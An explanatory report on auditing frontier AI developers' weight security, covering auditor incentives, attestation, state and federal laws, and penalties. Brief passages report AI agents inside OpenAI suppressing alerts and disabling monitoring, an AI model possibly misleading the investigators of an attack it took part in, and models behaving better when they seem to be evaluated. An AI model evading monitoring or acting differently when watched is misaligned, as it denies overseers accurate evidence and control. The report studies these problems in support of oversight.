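Auditors can reduce the risk from insiders by vetting staff and limiting what they can see. METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references and rehearses awkward questions with them (METR, 2026). It gives unreleased models animal codenames, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. It also warns staff not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to something, since enough denials would reveal by elimination what it has. Limiting access means that fewer colleagues can check a conclusion. Vetting also doesn't protect against stolen credentials, and METR's API key was stolen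 a month after it published this account.

### Queries and proofs in place of copies

In a supervised query, the auditor writes a question, an employee runs it on the developer's machines while the auditor watches, and the auditor takes away only the answer. For example, an auditor who asked which unexpected accounts had read the model's weights would receive a few account names but not the access log.

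The developer sees the auditor's query and could remove embarrassing entries before answering. To check for this, the auditor can have a tester create ten harmless violations without telling the staff who handle the query. If someone deletes a random fifth of the suspicious entries, the chance that all ten test entries survive is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The auditor has about an 89% chance of noticing, unless the staff recognise the test entries and leave them alone.

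Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the output of a model that the developer being audited may have built. Letting one vetted auditor read a random sample of the originals would provide some check.

Hardware attestation can show what software a server is running without giving the auditor access to the server. As the server starts, a chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version they have already reviewed. A match is evidence that the server loaded the approved software, such as a program designed to block exports of weights.

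Attestation can't reveal servers the developer never mentioned, or flaws the auditor missed in the approved program. The attestation key may not stay secret either. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted these keys from modern servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer with its own data centre has.

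A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A developer could give the auditor a hash of its access log, then prove that every recorded copy of the weights had two approvals, while keeping names and locations secret. But the proof covers only what is in the log, so it would miss a theft that someone had kept out of the log. The auditor also has to decide in advance exactly what to ask for, and proofs about large amounts of data take a lot of computing. For now, zero-knowledge proofs can support but not replace a human audit.

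### When a limit becomes obstruction

A security rule is reasonable if the auditor can still reach a conclusion while following it. Forbidding copies can be reasonable if the auditor may return to the log as often as necessary. A developer obstructs the audit if it allows only two afternoons to examine a million entries, or if it withholds the records for March as "sensitive" while supplying every other month.

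Section 5 of the U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act requires security limits on an IVO to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer that denies the required access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO must also report material limits on its access, so the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would learn that the March log was unavailable and could order another assessment, but only if the IVO knew the log was missing.

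The compliance audit in section 4(c) has weaker protection. A developer may restrict the auditor to protect its secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the bill does not require those limits to be narrow. The auditor must describe the method and the information reviewed, but is not expressly required to list what the developer withheld. Smaller developers that do not need an IVO would face only this audit, so the duty to record limits should apply here too.

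Some evaluators already voluntarily disclose limits on what they can publish. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it stated that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers could take that into account, though they couldn't know what an unapproved version would have contained. Anthropic's October agreement goes further. According to CNA, the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing the hidden text. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

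### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews can reveal problems that no document mentions, but employees need to know what they may say. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (recounted in Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*).

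Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

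Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had recently opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not describe the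 breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

A later Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, links the investigation to a September press report on the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face attack with two others, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the press. Security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice.

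Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right, and the messages that might have helped are gone. Disappearing messages protect secrets if somebody steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence of whether a conversation was harmless. An approved channel that keeps a protected record would be fairer to both the company and its employees, especially with written rules on what employees may share. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architecture.

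Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If that fear is widespread, an auditor's right to interview staff will be much less useful. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include outside auditors.

### After the report is filed

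The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions in the public version of an IVO's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, safety or privacy. If the federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general considers a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days on request and may read the original in private. Section 4 provides no such review for compliance audits.

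A reviewer who has read the full version can also tell the public whether the redacted parts matter, though this is useful only if the reviewer is free to give either answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance.

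Without an exemption, public-records laws could let anyone request what a developer has filed. California exempts both incident reports and developers' summaries of risks from internal use. The state gives access to reports about internal use only to officials with a specific need to know. Officials must also consider the risks to trade secrets and security when they pass incident reports to other parts of government.

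The federal bill has a similar need-to-know rule for incident reports and internal-risk summaries. It exempts an IVO's reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but section 4 does not exempt incident reports or compliance audits. Developers would probably have to rely on FOIA's general protection for trade secrets and confidential business information, which invites disputes over each document.

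State attorneys general can also opt in to receive IVO reports. Under one clause, developers send them redacted copies, but another clause appears to offer them the full reports. If 20 states opted in and received full reports, at least 24 organizations would hold them, including the developer, the IVO, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department. The federal exemption covers what the Under Secretary receives, so whether the states' copies stayed confidential would depend on 20 state public-records laws.

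### The regulator as a target

Confidentiality rules do not stop hackers from breaking into a regulator's systems. In January 2024 a hacker broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system run by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Chemical plants had used it to send the government their security plans and vulnerability assessments. The hacker exploited a remote-access device made by the company Ivanti, installed a hidden control program on it and accessed that program several times over two days.

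CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied data. It had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. But it could not rule out unauthorized access, so in June it warned the plants and people whose information the system held. CISA will also receive reports under the pending CIRCIA rule.

Hackers have stolen confidential filings from a financial regulator. In 2016 they broke into EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, and copied companies' earnings announcements before publication. According to the SEC, traders used the announcements to make at least $4.1 million.

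A detailed audit report would be more useful to a thief than a state's short incident report, because it could describe every weak point between the internet and the weights. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the developer's premises and keeping only a hash, which would reveal whether the developer later substituted a different version. But they would have to travel to consult the evidence and depend on the developer to preserve it.

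Deleting old files would help too. Congress had let the chemical security programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, but the plants' security plans were still on the server.

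## Who should audit AI developers, and who should pay them?

An auditor who has seen a developer's access logs must also be willing to report any problems in them. Under the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither allows a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor who files a harsh report can still lose next year's contract.

Evaluators already feel pressure to stay on good terms with AI developers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters'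 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds and could shop around for the rating they wanted.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

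These plants could no longer choose their auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then back-checked a random fifth of the readings by repeating them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

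Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and reported more honestly at the plants where they were assigned and centrally paid. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the false reports came from their incentives. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

### What carries over to AI security

An AI auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has the same reason to soften a finding as an auditor in Gujarat. Back-checks could also work for AI audits. If an auditor runs 50 tests of a developer's weight security, a second team could repeat ten of them, chosen at random after the first auditor has filed. If the second team found that a contractor's maintenance account could read the weights, and the first report had left this out, the regulator would have a reason to question the first auditor. The developer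 would need to preserve its permissions and logs from the date of the first test, or the second team might be examining a different system.

But a plant's emissions can be measured against a legal limit, and two competent engineers should get similar readings. Competent security auditors could disagree in good faith about whether keeping logs for thirty days is long enough. Back-checks therefore suit compliance audits and factual tests better than adequacy assessments. An AI auditor may also miss a problem through lack of skill, which changing who pays the auditor would not fix.

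Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. Random assignment would offer little variety if only two or three auditors were qualified. Each new auditor would be another organization that knows where a developer's defences are weak. Keeping the same auditor for, say, three years would limit that exposure but give the auditor more time to form ties with the company.

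The plants had reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could punish severe violations. Honest audits of AI developers may achieve less if officials receive only a redacted version, as in Illinois.

### Supervising auditors that companies still pay

American public companies still pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors now have a supervisor. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

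The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, and can fine or ban them. It also reviews samples of their finished audits, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the others. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the board, also gave a committee of independent directors the choice of auditor and stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit.

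Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that did not let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors that faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Inspection also has not made audits reliable. The PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, though it picks many of them because they look risky.

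The table compares several arrangements on the points that the Gujarat experiment changed.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineers who repeat a fifth of the readings |
| US listed companies | The company's independent directors | The company | PCAOB |
| Illinois act | The developer | The developer | No licensing body |
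| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Commerce Department |
| California's 2026 laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Government Operations Agency |
| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | Developers | The state |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license IVOs and could revoke a licence, but that threat is weaker for an auditor with few clients. Suppose an IVO has five clients, each worth the same in future fees, and would lose one of them by reporting a serious flaw. If it hides the flaw, it keeps that client, but if the department finds out, it loses its licence and all five. An IVO that cared only about money would hide the flaw unless the chance of discovery was above one in five. With two clients, the chance would have to be above one in two. An IVO could easily have just two clients,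 since the IVO requirement covers only very large developers.

If the government assigns auditors, an auditor no longer loses a client by writing a harsh report, so even a small chance of losing its licence gives it a reason to report honestly. The department might still hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed. Arthur Andersen's collapse left just four global accounting firms to audit most large companies.

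### California's registry and voluntary licence

California now regulates AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, on IVOs, and AB 1405, on a registry of auditors. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, developers need not engage an IVO or undergo an audit under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also calls the framework voluntary.

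From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a developer follows the framework required by SB 53, but not testing whether a model can hack a server or doing an audit only to satisfy the Illinois act.

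Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They cannot assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer in the previous twelve months. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which may conflict with a developer's right under the Illinois act to stop its auditor from retaining materials. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

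An auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks can also apply to become an IVO. It may accept "reasonable market rates" from the developer, but not payment that depends on the results. The agency must set up procedures for suspending IVOs and consider grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The theft of METR's API key in March suggests that even a respected evaluator might have to answer for such a lapse.

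The earlier version of SB 813 that the California State Assembly analysed would have created a new commission and let IVOs assess models against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law. The final law gives the commission's work to an existing agency. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 does not set up a programme for inspecting finished audits like the PCAOB's. Under AB 1405 the agency can investigate alleged violations, so someone would usually have to suspect a bad audit before the agency looked into it.

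Developers have one legal incentive to volunteer for an audit. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, having been audited under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm writing on Mondaq expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A plaintiff could also ask to see the report, and an ignored warning about weak access controls would hurt the developer. A company that wants only the legal benefit therefore has a reason to prefer an auditor who finds little.

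### The order and the November recommendations

Newsom signed a further order nine days later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and told the agency to set up the registry by 1 December 2027. It also asked for advice by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside large developers' labs for periodic audits
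- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing
- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that developers must report

The agency consulted outside experts Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the result. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

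Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn California's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

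CalMatters reports that the recommendations call for the state only to "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors. This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. Without it, California would have stricter standards and stronger supervision, but developers would still choose their own auditors.

Another recommendation is to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. This would make thorough audits slightly more expensive, giving developers an incentive to buy less thorough ones. A levy based on company size, like the PCAOB's, would avoid this incentive.

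None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he does not commit to assigning auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside checks before any law requires them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

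Anthropic acted on its pledge in October by admitting the six METR employees, while OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors on 9 October. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers may make its remaining staff less willing to talk to those assessors. Both companies made these promises voluntarily and could end the arrangements.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that embedded auditors will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticize them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and embedded auditors can talk to the storage engineers more easily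 because they work in the same building.

As a compromise, embedded evaluators could collect the evidence while colleagues who never work at the company write the conclusions. Fixed terms for the embedded evaluators would also help. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner who leads a company's financial audit to rotate off after five years.

### Who could do the work

Two of the best-known evaluators are METR and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Each had at most a few dozen employees in 2025. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. Its policy has been to refuse payment from developers for evaluations but accept free access to models and computing credits. Apollo began with philanthropic grants.

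Free credits can still make an evaluator dependent on the developer. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators needed an AI model to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so much on AI. An investigator with its own budget could at least have checked a sample with a different company's model.

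Commercial firms have more money but closer ties to developers. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models for clients including OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Its work for these developers gives it useful experience, but also a strong incentive to keep them as clients.

The large accounting firms have far more people. Deloitte had about 470,000 employees in 2025, though few of them would know how to investigate a break-in at a training cluster. California treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of AB 1405's independence and reporting requirements. But some of these firms also do business with AI developers. Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Anthropic's Claude available to all its staff. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's business product in 2024, so it would have an obvious conflict of interest if it audited OpenAI.

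Public bodies do not depend on developers' fees. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, tests models with public money. But developers give it access voluntarily, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The European Commission can demand access and call on a scientific panel, to which it appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to TNW. A public auditor may still struggle to match developers' salaries, and ministers might discourage findings that embarrass an important national company.

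### Objections to mandatory audits

The shortage of qualified auditors is a good reason to start with the largest developers, as Illinois does. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. That would be very hard to achieve when auditing a whole company, but a review of weight security needs a narrower group, mainly specialists in storage, networks, access control and insider threats. Banks and cloud companies already employ such people. Guaranteed demand for audits would also give firms a reason to train more.

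Experts move between the organisations that write, enforce and follow these rules. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, one author has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread scarce knowledge, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it. AB 1405's twelve-month rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor, but the Mondaq account mentions no similar limit on moves from an auditor to a developer.

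AI audits also have no agreed standard. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for one, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and get the same access as a developer's own safety staff. They also want developers to admit more than one group, which would make an overly lenient evaluator easier to notice.

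SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It also requires the agency, where practicable, to accept earlier audits that meet its requirements. This saves money, but a general security certificate that did not cover the weights should not count as evidence that they are safe. Legislatures do not need to wait for a complete standard, because auditors can already test basic facts, such as whether a departed employee can still open the weights file.

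An audit can also give false reassurance. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August that models adapt their behaviour to the person they seem to be talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator could therefore see better behaviour than the public gets. This matters less for weight security, because a storage server's permissions do not depend on who is inspecting them, but managers can correct problems just before a scheduled visit. Unannounced tests and a complete history of changes to the settings would reduce that risk.

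Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Facebook's privacy assessments support his concern, and the Gujarat results suggest that the design of the requirement matters. The plants had to be audited under both systems, but auditors reported far more honestly when the plants did not choose or pay them.

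The cost of audits could favour large companies, though the proposed thresholds exclude most small ones. OpenAI's $400,000 of credits equals 0.08% of the Illinois act's annual revenue threshold. A full audit would cost more, since that figure excludes the investigators' time and covers only one incident. The burden could be heavier under the FRONTIER Act, whose lower revenue threshold would cover start-ups that spend heavily on AI but earn little.

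Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. If contributions rose with revenue, a start-up would pay less than Google for the same audit. But if each developer could still choose its own auditor, auditors would have the same reason to please developers as before.

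## What makes these duties hard to enforce?

No matter how auditors are paid, they cannot fine a developer that hides a theft. An attorney general or the European Commission has to learn of the theft, prove that the developer broke the law, and win a penalty large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

### Who can sue, and for how much

In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to report an incident, fail to publish or file a required document, make a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or violate their own framework. New York and Illinois penalize the same conduct, and Illinois also penalizes developers that fail to have an audit. Both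 states allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Legislators had considered much larger penalties. California cut its maximum from $10 million while SB 53 was still a bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists New York's original limits as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. At the signing ceremony in Illinois, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

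Illinois and New York rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts. Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds no such express clause in California's law. The Illinois and New York acts leave other legal claims intact, so a hospital attacked with a stolen model could still sue the developer for negligence if it could show which model the attackers had used.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. The U.S. attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who opts in. States could act when the federal government did not, but a federal suit would block or pause a state suit over the same violations, so a weak federal case could stop or delay a stronger state one.

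An IVO could refer violations to these officials, but the bill would make it very hard to sue the IVO itself over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. For carelessness alone, an IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine negligent as well as intentional violations, including incomplete answers to its requests for information.

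| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum main penalty | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | None in the penalty section |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The state office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The state agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering |
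| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Federal attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day | Injunctions; $10,000 a day for not registering |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model |

### When hiding a breach pays

Suppose reporting a breach would cost a developer C in lost customers, investigations and repairs. If the developer hides the breach, officials will discover this with probability p and impose a penalty F. A developer that cares only about money will hide the breach if p × F is less than C.

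If reporting a breach would cost a company $50 million, a $1 million fine would never deter it from concealing the breach, because even certain discovery would cost $49 million less than reporting. With a $300 million fine, reporting becomes cheaper on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 50/300, or one in six.

State penalties stay far below $50 million even when several apply. Suppose that in each state the developer fails to report an incident, violates its framework and lies about it. California could impose $3 million. New York and Illinois could each impose $7 million if their courts counted the second and third violations as subsequent ones. The total of $17 million wouldn't deter the company. The reporting penalty would not apply if the breach were a theft of model weights that injured nobody.

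The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties could reach $300 million for a report that was 300 days late, but only $30 million for one that was 30 days late. A company might therefore still risk hiding a breach that it expected to become public soon. Daily penalties also discourage late reporting, because after 200 days of silence a company would be admitting to a violation that carries a penalty of up to $200 million.

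In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. If we ignore exchange rates, the threshold is the same, one in six. But regulators and courts often impose less than the maximum, and a company that expects to pay a tenth of the maximum would not be deterred.

The calculation so far assumes that a company avoids all the cost of disclosure by hiding a breach. If the breach becomes public anyway, customers may still leave, and they may be angrier about the cover-up than about the breach. The table adds these losses, with an assumed $200 million for the cover-up.

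| What discovery would cost the developer | Total | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One state fine | $1 million | Never cheaper |
| Three violations in each of three states | $17 million | Never cheaper |
| Federal penalty for a report 300 days late | $300 million | 17% |
| One state fine and the original cost of disclosure | $51 million | 98% |
| The same, plus lost business from the cover-up | $251 million | 20% |

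On these assumptions, the risk of losing its reputation deters a company far more than a state fine does. But this deterrent works best when customers can easily switch, and a developer with the strongest model on the market might lose few of them.

Managers decide whether a company complies, and their interests can differ from the company's. A manager whose bonus depends on closing a funding round next month may hide a breach even if hiding it leaves the company worse off on average. None of the main penalties in the state laws or the federal bill falls on an individual. Prosecutors had to use older criminal laws to convict Uber's security chief for concealing a breach.

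A law could require a named executive to certify each year that the company had reported every incident it was required to. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could be prosecuted. But executives might protect themselves by asking not to be told about ambiguous events.

### What officials would have to prove

Officials first have to establish that the law applies to the company. Under the American laws, that depends on how much computing power the company used for training, which many companies do not publish. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI as a publicly known large frontier developer. New York and Illinois will require large developers to register and will publish a list of them. A company that stayed off the list for a year would risk daily fines totaling $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the costs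 of running the scheme.

#### Time limits that reward not looking

All the American reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that doesn't monitor its weights may never have to report a theft. Officials may be able to use the developer's framework instead, since it must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents. If the developer promises a continuous alarm in its framework and engineers switch the alarm off, it has violated the framework even if nobody stole anything. But this approach doesn't help if the developer promised only "appropriate monitoring".

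#### Records that are missing or privileged

None of the three state laws sets a minimum period for keeping access logs, though they require developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years. A developer that redacts a sentence about its logs in 2027 must keep that sentence until 2032 but could delete the logs after a month. American courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before then is usually lawful.

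The software under investigation can sometimes affect the evidence. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. An agent, an intruder or an employee might therefore have caused a gap in the records, and officials would need a separate record to find out which.

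A company that investigates a breach through its lawyers can claim legal privilege over the findings. Privilege protects confidential legal advice and some work done for a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a developer can't withhold an access log just because its lawyers have a copy. But if the original log is gone, the lawyers' report may be the only full account of the breach.

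American courts have ruled differently on whether companies can withhold such reports. In 2015 a federal court let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from an investigation done for its lawyers, partly because Target had run a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes. In 2020 another court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside report on its breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of litigation. A law could avoid much of this dispute by requiring companies to keep a factual record of every incident, with times, accounts and files, separate from any legal advice. Companies might then record as little as possible.

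#### A framework that the developer can weaken

A developer may change its own framework at any time. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, and the other two states have the same rule. A weaker version can therefore apply for a month before outsiders hear of it.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to review every month which accounts can read the weights, and its staff miss the review in May. In June the company changes "monthly" to "yearly" and publishes a reason. It still violated the framework in May, but from June it complies while protecting its weights less well. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act could stop the worst reductions, and an IVO could criticize others, but state officials would have no clear violation to pursue.

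Misleading statements are also hard to prove. All three state laws exempt statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so officials need evidence of what its managers knew. The federal bill is narrower and would prohibit only knowingly inaccurate statements in the reports that accompany new models. That clause would not cover a false claim in a blog post about weight security, though the FTC might still treat the claim as deceptive.

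DLA Piper interprets the Illinois act as giving no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The attorney general could try to subpoena the full report, but would first need to suspect a problem, and the redacted version might omit the finding that would raise suspicion.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The New York and Illinois duties have not taken effect, and the European Commission has had the power to fine model developers for only months. The most important case so far is the lawsuit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack.

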